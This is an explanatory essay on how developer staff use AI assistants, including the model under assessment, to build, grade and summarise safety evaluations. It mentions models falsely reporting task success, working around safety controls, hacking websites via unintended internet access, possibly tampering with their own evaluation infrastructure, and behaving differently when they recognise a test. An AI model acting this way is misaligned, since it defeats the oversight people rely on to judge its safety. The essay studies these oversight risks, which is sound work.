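# Developer staff's reliance on the AI system they are assessing

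## How a developer assesses a model, and where AI help enters

Before a company releases a large AI model, its staff test the model and judge whether it is safe enough. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the findings inform decisions about whether to release the model, which safeguards to ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. Staff now do much of this work with help from AI models, sometimes including the model being tested. These models write test code, grade answers, summarise records and draft text.

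An *assessor* is a member of a developer's staff who produces or reviews evidence about whether a model is safe. The *assessed model* is the one whose safety they are judging, and the *assistant* is whichever AI model they use for help.

### The people and their documents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described how it divides the work of assessing them. Other developers may divide it differently. Evaluation engineers build the tests and run them on versions of the model that are still in training. According to Anthropic's job advert *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, they are involved from defining what to measure through to interpreting the results. Alignment researchers study whether models behave as their developers intend, which includes testing whether models stay honest and harmless in a broad range of circumstances, according to Anthropic's team page *Alignment*.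 Another group, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, looks for the upper limit of what a model can do in areas such as cybersecurity.

Internal reviewers then look for flaws in what these teams have written, and executives sign off. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, and a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks, and the two decided which level of safeguards the model needed. The groups can be small. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had four authors and two internal reviewers.

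Outside evaluators also take part, but until recently they saw much less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes checked part of Anthropic's August 2026 argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, using only the report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A reviewer who sees only the report has to rely on the work the staff did to produce it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would now get access like an employee's.

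All these people work with four kinds of document or product. The first is the *evaluation*, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Safety evaluations mostly test what a model tends to do, by checking whether it does the right thing when given a certain input. Anthropic explains that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, so the claim is only as sound as those tests.

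A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and the release decision. The Opus 4.6 system card is more than 200 pages long. A *risk report* is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as a group, including any it runs only internally. It considers both the models' properties and the safeguards around them. The company expected to publish a new risk report every three to six months.

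A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Anthropic's policy at the time of Opus 4.6 called for something close to it, an "affirmative case", once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Staff would have to identify the main risks from a model that pursued the wrong goals and explain how they had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The sabotage chapter of the February risk report already has this structure. It rests on four claims, one of which is that the model could not have undermined the company's assessment of it. Much of the argument depends on evaluation results, so a flaw in how staff built or read an evaluation can weaken much of the argument too.

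### One evaluation in seven steps

In an invented example, with invented figures, an engineer wants to find out whether a new model tells the user when it cannot finish a programming job, or fakes a result and reports success. The work has seven steps: choosing what to test, writing the test code, running it, grading the answers, reading transcripts, writing up, and deciding.

To choose what to test, an engineer used to read records of earlier models at work, perhaps for a week, to see what goes wrong. An assistant can now list twelve candidate failures in a minute, with false reports of success at the top. If the engineer works from that list, a failure missing from it will probably not be tested, and the gap is hard to notice because twelve plausible items look like a full set. Two software practitioners encountered something similar in September 2026, though with a commercial product and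 no safety question at stake. *Claude’s new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) recounts a livestream in which Husain and Isaac Flath tried Anthropic's tool on conversations from an apartment-leasing chatbot. Before either of them had reviewed the conversations, the assistant offered a menu of possible failures and recommended one, about the rules for transferring calls. They couldn't tell whether it was a real failure, but they took the recommendation because they thought typical users would.

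For the test code, the engineer needs three hundred programming jobs, each impossible because some file is missing, and a simulated computer for the model to work on. Assistants can write all of this. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) presents a command that builds an evaluation inside a developer's own codebase, again for products. An engineer who hands over this work also gives up the decision about what counts as "honest about failure". If every job the assistant writes fails with an error message, the test leaves out jobs where a calculation runs but returns nonsense, and a model might misreport those far more often. The engineer can read the code, but a busy person will read only a dozen of the three hundred jobs.

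The engineer then runs the test, repeating each job ten times for a total of 3,000 runs. Some runs break, for example when a connection drops or a simulated computer crashes. The assistant diagnoses and patches the faults, then discards 140 runs as technical failures, so it has decided which runs count. If some of those crashes happened because the model was forcing a fake result through, those discarded runs were the ones most worth examining.

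Settings also affect the results at this step. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a text-only command window, Anthropic measured Opus 4.6 at 55.1 per cent with the model's effort set to low and 65.4 per cent with it set to maximum. In another test, an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in stages) more than doubled the performance achieved with the standard one. These are capability scores, but there is no obvious reason why settings wouldn't affect a measure of honesty too. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating the model itself.

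Grading the remaining 2,860 answers is too much for one person, so the engineer uses a grader. Claude Code Docs' *Test plugins with evals* defines a grader as a pass/fail check on what the model produced. Some graders simply search for a phrase. Others use a second model, called a *grader model*, to apply a rubric, or written list of criteria, to the reply. Some companies keep people involved in grading. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, went from manual grading to grader models whose criteria its product team wrote, with people checking the grades from time to time.

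The grader model takes over the borderline cases, which decide the result in the invented evaluation. It marks 86 answers, or 3 per cent, as false reports of success. Another 120 answers state that the job is complete but mention, near the end of a long message, that the model used placeholder data. The grader model passes these as honest. A stricter reader would fail them, which would raise the rate to 7 per cent. The previous model hardly ever wrote such messages and scored 5 per cent on either reading. The new model therefore rates as more or less honest than the previous one depending on how the grader model judges these 120 answers, and the engineer may never have known that there was a judgement to make.

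A *transcript* is the full record of what a model received, wrote and did, and assessors read transcripts to find out what produced a score. They have good reason to want an AI's help, because some behaviour is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety controls during internal use, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs the company monitored. Someone who read a hundred outputs a day would need more than three months, on average, to find one case. In the example, the assistant sorts the 86 failures into four groups, names each group, and suggests six transcripts, which the engineer reads. The assistant has therefore chosen both what a person sees of the assessed model and the terms used to describe it. People are likely to react differently to a group called "over-optimistic status updates" than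 to one called "lies to the user", even if the transcripts in it are the same.

At the write-up stage, the assistant turns the scores and group summaries into two paragraphs, which the engineer corrects. The assistant therefore makes the first decision about what leads, which caveats to include and how strong the adjectives are. The adjectives matter because developers often state risk in words. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Readers learned from that one word that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left the company less certain.

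Human judgment should be most evident when the developer makes its decision. By then the honesty result is one line among hundreds, and a reviewer might ask an assistant to summarise the evidence or list its weak points. The assistant would then partly determine which results get attention and which questions the reviewer puts to the team. This would matter less if fixed thresholds settled the outcome, but they often don't. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which Anthropic could no longer rule out dangerous research ability on tests alone, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with powerful enough ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later system card, says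 that staff gather a lot of data and then go by "vibes", but adds that most of the resulting decisions are good. Even so, an assessor who goes by an overall impression is relying on something formed during the earlier steps, while working with the assistant.

### Whose model is helping

The assistant in this example could be the assessed model itself. Anthropic notes in the February risk report that it uses its frontier models internally before releasing them, so assessors can have the new model available while they are still judging it, and it may well be the most capable one they have. The assistant could also be a predecessor, an older model from the same company, whose habits staff have had months to learn. Another company's model would probably be the most independent choice, but an awkward one, since the assessors might have to show a competitor how their unreleased model behaves. A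 single evaluation can combine these options, for example by having the assessed model write the code and a predecessor grade the answers.

A predecessor is only partly independent of its successor, because a developer usually trains successive models on overlapping data with similar methods. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training summary for Mythos 5.2 and those for earlier models. Older models can also produce training data for newer ones. Anthropic, for example, lists synthetic data from other models as part of the training data for Mythos 5.1. Another company's model is also only partly independent, because it will have been trained on much of the same public internet.

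Over the seven steps, the assistant offered a list, wrote and repaired some code, applied a rubric, picked six transcripts and drafted two paragraphs, all on request and most of it probably done well. The engineer may have ended up with a better evaluation than one person could have built alone. But each piece of help also involved a decision that the engineer would otherwise have had to make. The assistant never told anyone that the new model was safe, and a colleague who searched the whole exchange would find no attempt at persuasion. This leaves open whether an assistant's help can change what assessors conclude without the assistant arguing for a conclusion.

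## What developers have disclosed about using models to assess models

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "extensively" while assessing it. They used the model through Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run programs, to debug the evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems while short of time. The disclosure takes up less than a page, in a passage on evaluation integrity under time pressure. Because Anthropic was describing its own assessors, this is direct evidence that they relied on the model. Neither this disclosure nor the later ones measure how that reliance affected anyone's judgment.

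### Repairs to the test equipment

Changes to the infrastructure that runs a test can affect scores. The same card describes how Anthropic's staff set up the command-window test Terminal-Bench 2.0. They ran each of the 89 tasks in its own isolated computing environment, guaranteed it the resources that the benchmark specifies, set a hard ceiling at three times that amount, and kept the benchmark's time limits. They ran every task 15 times, in three batches at different times, to even out fluctuations. If tasks keep crashing and someone's fix raises the ceiling or loosens a time limit, scores may go up even though the model hasn't changed. Most such fixes are routine, and a capable model probably makes many of them better than a tired engineer would. But some of them determine what counts as a fair run. Anthropic did not list the fixes that Opus 4.6 made, so outsiders can't tell how many were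 of that kind.

The amount of testing helps explain why staff wanted the model's help. They tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, versions saved at different points in training, some with safety training and some without. On tests that involve working through a task with tools, they sampled each snapshot more than once. For many of the dangerous-capability tests, they reported the highest score from any snapshot. This guards against underestimating the model's capabilities because one snapshot did badly, but not against a fault in the shared test equipment, which could lower every snapshot's score.

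Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could tamper with the infrastructure that measures its capabilities. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" or rely on a model for work that affects whether an evaluation can be trusted. The company said it was monitoring this risk and developing mitigations.

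Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk from Opus 4.6 was not significant. It considered models trained under its current standard practices unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and its staff had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Both reasons concern the model's goals, so they address only the first danger. A model with no hidden aims can still misdiagnose a crash, and an engineer who doesn't understand the resulting patch will accept the mistake. Nothing in the passage explains why that would be rare or harmless. The second reason is also weaker if any of the equipment that Opus 4.6 repaired was used in the tests for hidden goals, because the finding of no evidence would then depend partly on the model's own repairs. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested Opus 4.6. This gives some protection, since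 a fault in Anthropic's equipment need not affect theirs.

Anthropic has treated ordinary mistakes differently from one document to the next. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, published on 10 February, covers cases where a model alters the results of safety research "inadvertently", and lists innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as one way harm could occur. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a similar document from April about Claude Mythos Preview, excludes "honest mistakes" from its threat model. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August risk report also leaves them out, and objects to the omission. Mowshowitz points to failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz says most of the harm there was incidental, and that it included damage to model training and with it to safety research.

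The narrower scope is defensible because a risk report needs a limited subject, and deliberate sabotage by a model could do far more damage than a botched script. But models' everyday influence on assessors comes mostly from honest help, some of it wrong or incomplete. That help could change assessors' conclusions even if the developer is right that its models are not sabotaging anything.

### Scoring the training environments

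The February sabotage report also describes a second use of a model, this time a predecessor, and in this case readers can trace how the developer used the model's output in its safety argument.

Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. A training environment is a task with its instructions, tools and rule for giving reward. The risk is that some environments reward power-seeking, for instance because gathering resources or influence helps the model score well, and that the model then also seeks power in real use. Anthropic argued that its environments are generally too narrow to encourage much power-seeking.

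The company acknowledged in a footnote that this claim came from researchers' intuition. It knew of no satisfactory definition of "narrow", so it tried to quantify the intuition. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 extensive information about how each environment worked, including the full training codebase, and asked it to score the environment from 0 (a typical, well-defined task that raised no concern) to 100 (a highly concerning task). It told the model to look for far-reaching real-world goals and for tasks where control or influence would help. The model also had to summarise the task, answer yes or no on whether it had found anything concerning, and identify the language or structure responsible.

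No environment scored above 18. The result leaves out a small minority in which the grader failed to run.

The number supports the statement that the environments are narrow. That statement in turn supports the first of the report's main claims, that a model trained by Anthropic's current practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. The second claim is that testing found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and the third is that the model could hardly have hidden them. Anthropic considered none of the three sufficient alone. From all three together, it judged the chance of dangerous goals to be very low. Taking its safeguards into account as well, it called the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage "very low but not negligible".

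The system card gives the first of those claims, in almost the same words, as its first reason for not worrying about Opus 4.6 repairing its own test equipment. The case for trusting one model's help therefore rests in small part on another model's scores. The scores put a figure on what had until then been an impression, but the claim would still have other support without them, such as experience with Opus 4.5 in wide use and the difficulty Anthropic's researchers had in deliberately producing subtly misaligned models.

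The figure of 18 is hard to interpret because the scale defines only its two ends. It may be reassuring, or it may be what this grader gives to anything that looks a little odd. The highest-scoring environments hint at the second reading. In them, the model solved maths problems under a prompt that used inoculation prompting, a technique that openly permits some unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave more broadly. Maths problems are very narrow tasks, so the grader may have been reacting to the strange wording of the prompt rather than to any opening for power-seeking.

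The footnote also doesn't mention testing the grader on an environment built to reward power-seeking. Such a test would have taken little effort, and it would have shown whether the grader could give a high score when one was warranted. Without it, a maximum score of 18 is consistent with either all the environments being harmless or the grader being unable to recognise the bad ones.

In April Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos Preview, using an early version of that model as the grader instead of a predecessor. New instructions told the grader not to dismiss an environment merely because it was a simulation, and to ask what habits a high reward would teach the model and whether they would be worrying after release. This time Anthropic's staff reviewed every environment that scored above 5, and evaluated by hand the 0.3 per cent in which the grader kept failing. They found nothing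 concerning in either group.

The highest score was again no more than 18. Scores may have stayed within this limit across two graders and two versions of the instructions because the environments are mild, or because closely related models use such a scale in similar ways.

The manual review is a clear improvement, especially for environments where the grader failed, because an environment that causes the grader to fail might well be unusual. For the rest, a person who reads the environments scoring above 5 will find out whether any are worse than their scores suggest, but would miss an environment that scored 3 and deserved 60. Reviewing a random sample of low scorers would help with that. The public version of the appendix mentions no such sample, though it has a redaction at this point.

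Anthropic added that the results matched its existing understanding of its environments. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems when reviewers have already seen the scores and expect to find nothing. It would be stronger evidence if some reviewers had first scored a few dozen environments without seeing the model's scores.

A separate, broader check in April shows that problems get past such processes. Before training, Anthropic evaluated its environments for reward hacks (ways to earn the reward without doing the task) and for mismatches between what a prompt asks and what the reward encourages. It found and fixed numerous problems, but it knew from worrying behaviour during training that it had missed some and trained on them. It had not measured how effective the process was. For Opus 4.6, some of the tools that brought such mismatches to researchers' attention already had AI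 assistance built in, and researchers using such tools spend their time on what the tools flag.

### The August report and Mythos 5.2

By August 2026, models were helping to review the argument as well as to produce the evidence. Anthropic's risk report from that month includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment" within its case on misalignment. Mowshowitz, who is concerned that a company tends to manage a measurement once it knows what it will measure, says the review raises the same concern.

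The same report also describes how a model helped investigate a lapse in safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic left its filters against biological weapons off for conversations with contractors. Claude Sonnet 5 screened contractor transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. A human team could not have read millions of conversations, so the realistic alternative was to review a small sample or nothing. But an estimate of the damage then depends as much on the transcripts the model did not flag as on those it did.

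Mowshowitz's sharpest criticism of the August report concerns Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would have picked up seriously misbehaving models. Mowshowitz points out that in one of the company's evaluations the AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, that three of the incidents involved hacking real websites, and that the company found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz presents this as a failure of monitoring and does not blame AI help for it. It is still relevant to the Opus 4.6 disclosure, because assessors missed a large fault in evaluation infrastructure for some time and could miss an AI assistant's faulty repair in the same way.

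Mowshowitz also complains that the report concedes versions of several objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. The overall verdict is still moderately favourable, and Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things it had no duty to disclose.

The November system card for Mythos 5.2 relies on a model to assess evaluation awareness, which is whether Mythos 5.2 recognises that it is being tested and acts on it. No person can observe this directly. cheema (2026) describes the procedure in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity goes through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge, which cheema takes to be a model, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence of awareness is weak, or that the awareness is present but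 unconnected to the model's behaviour. Scores of 6 or more mean that the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These percentages depend on how the judge separates a 5 from a 6, which requires deciding whether the model did something because it took the situation for a test. Unless the same judge scored all the models in the same way, part of the rise could come from differences in judging.

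cheema's own complaints are that the card's wording leaves the prevalence of evaluation awareness unclear, and that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The second matters more for anyone who has to decide how far to trust the audit. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit results look too good, and 43 per cent gives no idea by how much.

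Staff also used the new models for ordinary work before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during prerelease testing, the two models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. An engineer who has seen a model do this is likely to have an opinion of it before reading its safety results. The announcement doesn't identify those engineers as assessors, but the staff survey for Opus 4.6 showed that some employees' impressions do count in a release decision.

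### How much of the work models do

Company-wide figures give some idea of the scale. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The August risk report said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A securities filing put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 per cent, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, published by the news site Infobae in October.

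In the same filing, Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. At that rate, a hypothetical engineer who used to contribute 100 lines a day would now contribute over 4,500, too many to read with the attention they gave to 100 lines of their own. The warning about code changes that teams don't fully understand dates from February, when the share was presumably lower.

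In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models.

These numbers cover the whole company, not assessors in particular, and the share for evaluation code could be above or below the average. Evaluation engineers are probably not a large exception, since they write software all day with the same tools as their colleagues, but nobody outside the company can give a percentage for their code. The share of code written also doesn't measure how carefully people read it.

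### Outside evaluators and other companies

Outside reviewers can check some of this, depending on what the developer lets them see. METR reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 using an unredacted copy and other materials. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. The review of the August misalignment argument was based only on the report. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

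Anthropic gave METR more information for its November review of the August report's section on automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

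That disagreement shows how much room for judgment there is even on a question with a stated threshold. A second group of assessors, who have not spent months working alongside the developer's staff and their assistant, is well placed to reveal such differences, but only if they examine the results and transcripts behind the write-up. Someone also has to request the review. According to Mowshowitz, the trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of the risk report but did not do so for the August one.

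Nearly all of this detail comes from Anthropic. Disclosure is a poor guide to which developers rely on models most, and ranking them by it would penalize the most candid. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also build coding models, and their assessors face the same long test runs and short deadlines. Outside evaluators have even fewer people for the work. A developer that has published nothing on the subject may be using models more heavily than Anthropic, with fewer checks or with better ones.

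The record is uneven even within Anthropic's documents, which identify the model that did a job more precisely than they describe what people did afterwards. The table lists the cases where a model helped assess a model, with the human check that the available descriptions mention.

| Task | Assistant | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging evaluation infrastructure, analysing results and fixing problems for Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, the assessed model | No specific check described; Anthropic warned that teams may accept changes they don't fully understand |
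| Scoring training environments for incentives to seek power, February 2026 | Opus 4.5, a predecessor | None described |
| The same scoring, April 2026 | An early version of Mythos Preview, the assessed model | Staff reviewed every environment scoring above 5 out of 100 and the 0.3 per cent where the grader failed |
| Flagging mismatches between prompts and rewards in the training of Opus 4.6 | Tools with AI assistance built in | Researchers look at what the tools flag |
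| Reviewing the August 2026 misalignment assessment | Claude | The model reviews a case that Anthropic makes; the company prints the review in its report |
| Scoring audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 for evaluation awareness | A judge model | None in the scoring scale that cheema quotes |

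## Influence without an act of persuasion

Researchers normally rely on grounds they have not checked, and it is often rational to do so. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that a person B who has no evidence for a claim can rationally believe it if B has good reason to think that another person, A, has evidence and has done the necessary work. This holds even if B could never carry out the inquiry or follow A's reasoning. B's position is one of *epistemic dependence*, which means believing something because another source says so, without being able to check all the grounds oneself.

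Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group then spent about 60 more analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig thought that someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who relied on others. By that standard, it is not unusual for an engineer to let an assistant grade 2,860 answers.

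But Hardwig also held that a chain of reliance must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, people examined the pictures. If an assistant grades 2,860 answers, possibly no person has read most of them, in which case the chain ends with the assistant. Hardwig thought a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert whose interests bias the testimony. He thought bias matters less among peers, because they can test each other's arguments and will detect it. An assessor can usually test any one piece of an assistant's work as a peer would, but doesn't have time to test most of it.

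### Colleague or instrument

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can judge experts without becoming one, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track record. The track record may be the most useful, because even a novice who can't predict an eclipse can see whether it happens on the predicted day.

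Assessors constantly get evidence of how well an assistant codes, because a repaired test environment either runs or crashes. They get much less evidence about its other help. Nothing that happens later will show whether the assistant picked the right six transcripts, or whether "over-optimistic status updates" was a fair name for a group of them. An assessor who trusts the assistant because its code has worked may therefore also trust it on tasks where nobody has tracked how well it does.

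Philosophers also distinguish trusting a person from relying on an instrument, because only a person can betray trust. Koskinen (2023) argued in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that scientists' reliance on instruments normally rests on trust in people. For example, a researcher who doesn't understand a telescope trusts the engineers who do. Many AI systems are too complex for anyone to fully understand, so nobody can take informed responsibility for how they reach their results.

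An assessor uses an AI assistant partly as an instrument and partly as a source whose word they take. Running a script that the assistant wrote is close to using an instrument, since a colleague can read and test the script. Accepting the assistant's list of twelve candidate failures is closer to taking a colleague's word about what matters. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) rejected both models for beliefs acquired from conversational AI and proposed a separate category.

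Whether staff see an AI assistant as an instrument or a colleague has practical consequences, because laboratories check the two differently. They calibrate an instrument against a known standard, and they expect a colleague to explain and defend a choice. An assistant may receive neither check if staff talk to it as they would to a colleague, and so never calibrate it, but regard its output as a tool's, and so never ask it to justify anything.

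### A definition by comparison

*Influence without persuasion* is a change in someone's judgment that comes from an assistant's ordinary help, without any single message containing an argument for the change. An assistant has influenced an assessor in this way if the assessor would have reached a different judgment with equally good help from an independent source, and was not persuaded by an argument in any single message.

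The comparison has to be with equally good help, because an assessor with help sees more evidence than one without and will often reach a different view for that reason alone. If the comparison were with no help, every benefit of assistance would count as influence. Two equally good helpers make about the same number of mistakes, of about the same seriousness, but they may make different ones.

Goldman's work gives "independent" a precise meaning. Suppose that one source, X, believes a hypothesis H, and a second source, Y, then agrees. Y's agreement should multiply a listener's odds on H by this ratio:

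P(Y agrees, given that X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes H and H is false)

If Y agrees 80 per cent of the time when X is right and 20 per cent of the time when X is wrong, the ratio is 4 and Y's agreement is evidence that X is right. If Y agrees 80 per cent of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector", and the extreme case is a guru's blind follower. A helper is independent in this sense to the degree that they would reject false claims that the assistant accepts.

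The closest published definition comes from work on deception. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the available relevant information and enough time to think. The definition depends on the statement's effects, regardless of the speaker's intent. It also covers true statements that give an unrepresentative picture, such as a news channel's constant reports of crimes by one group.

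Tarsney's benchmark is demanding for staff who work to a release date, because they never have semi-ideal conditions. Their judgment may fall short because of the deadline rather than the assistant. Comparing the judgments they reach with two different helpers under the same deadline isolates what the assistant contributed. But a difference between the two judgments doesn't show which is closer to the truth, so influence in this sense can also improve a judgment.

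Nobody can observe the comparison directly for one assessor on one occasion, so researchers would have to assign assessors at random to different helpers and compare the groups. That would be laborious, though perhaps less so than testing against Tarsney's benchmark, which Tarsney expected to take thousands of hours of human work for a single model.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deference and error

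*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses "influence" for any change that someone or something brings about in a person's beliefs or behaviour. It defines persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking in a way the person could resist. A plain summary might count as persuasion under that definition, since it also works through the reader's thinking. The everyday sense of persuasion, arguing for a conclusion, is narrower and more useful for studying assessors.

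Manipulation is harder to separate from influence without persuasion. Jones and Bergen define it as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Some other accounts require an intention to trick, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that requirement a poor fit for AI systems, which might manipulate people without anyone intending it. Some influence without persuasion could therefore be manipulation, for instance if an assistant's praise for a test design made the engineer less inclined to look for flaws in it. But a neutral list of six transcripts can change the result without exploiting any weakness.

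Deference is a conscious choice to adopt a source's view because of who or what the source is. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats it as rational only if the AI has shown that it is reliable, suits the subject and is open about its limitations. An assessor can apply those conditions when deciding whether to defer, but if a series of summaries and defaults has shifted their view, they never make that decision because the conclusion feels like their own.

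Comparing the AI system being assessed with an equally good independent helper mostly cancels out the effect of plain error, because both would make mistakes equally often. The comparison can still show differences in which mistakes they tend to make, or in how they handle choices where neither is mistaken.

### Three test cases

Suppose an assistant summarises the 86 failures from the invented honesty evaluation and leaves out one odd transcript, in which the model deleted a log file before reporting success. The engineer concludes that the failures were careless rather than deceptive. The definition counts the omission as influence if nine in ten other summarisers of equal quality would have kept the transcript, but if half would have dropped it too, its loss is largely bad luck, a risk with any short summary. To find out, somebody would have to commission several summaries from different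 sources.

It is less clear whether a default threshold in generated code counts as influence. Suppose the grader model scores each answer for dishonesty from 0 to 10, and the assistant's script counts only scores of 7 or above. The 120 borderline answers all score 5 or 6, so the script reports a failure rate of 3 per cent instead of 7 per cent. Independent programmers would have chosen different thresholds, because the task doesn't specify one. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to compare the engineer's judgment with a range of possible judgments, and the assistant counts as an influence only to the extent that its threshold differs from the usual choice.

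The engineer also shares responsibility for the result, because they asked for a working script but did not ask what it would count. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) describes users as active participants in their own deception, and the engineer did participate, although "deception" is too strong a word for a default of 7.

The definition also applies, rightly, to a human colleague who writes the first draft of every report. If the rest of the team edits those drafts, its conclusions may come to follow that colleague's sense of what is important. The team can ask the colleague for reasons, learn their blind spots and give the job to someone else. But changing the drafter may achieve little if every member of staff drafts with the same AI assistant.

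### Thirty small choices

Each of these examples involves a single choice, which will often make little difference, but an evaluation contains many such choices. The numbers below and the assumption that every choice has the same effect are illustrative.

Suppose an assessor with independent help would put the chance that a model is unsafe at 20 per cent. The odds (the chance that it is unsafe divided by the chance that it is safe) are then 0.25. The assistant makes thirty small framing choices, such as what to call a group of transcripts, which of two findings to put first or how strong an adjective to use, and each choice multiplies the assessor's odds by 0.97.

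One such choice lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.2425, which takes the probability from 20 per cent to about 19.5. Nobody would notice that difference, and few people could defend one figure over the other. Thirty such choices lower the odds to 0.25 × 0.97³⁰, or about 0.10, which is a probability of about 9 per cent. If the developer required extra safeguards at 10 per cent, those safeguards would no longer apply.

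The result depends on the choices pushing the estimate in the same direction. If each choice is equally likely to multiply the odds by 0.97 or divide them by it, the choices mostly cancel, and about four times in five the assessor's estimate ends up between 17 and 23 per cent. If twenty choices push the estimate down and ten push it up, it still falls to 15.6 per cent.

Strong evidence can outweigh the effect of these small choices. A transcript that an unsafe model is ten times as likely to produce as a safe one would raise the nudged assessor's estimate from 9 to 50 per cent, and an independent assessor's from 20 to 71 per cent. Small choices therefore matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, or when one of them keeps such a transcript from the assessor.

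*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models a similar accumulation in safety engineering, where four effects of AI assistance multiply one another. Both calculations are theoretical. They show that changes too small to notice could add up to one that matters, but not how large the effect is in a real assessment.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for concern has four premises:

1. Assessors rely on the assistant.
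2. This reliance changes their judgments.
3. The changes lean towards missing the assessed model's faults.
4. Existing checks do not correct them.

If all four are true, a developer's staff will judge a model to be safer than they would have with independent help, even though nobody argued for that conclusion.

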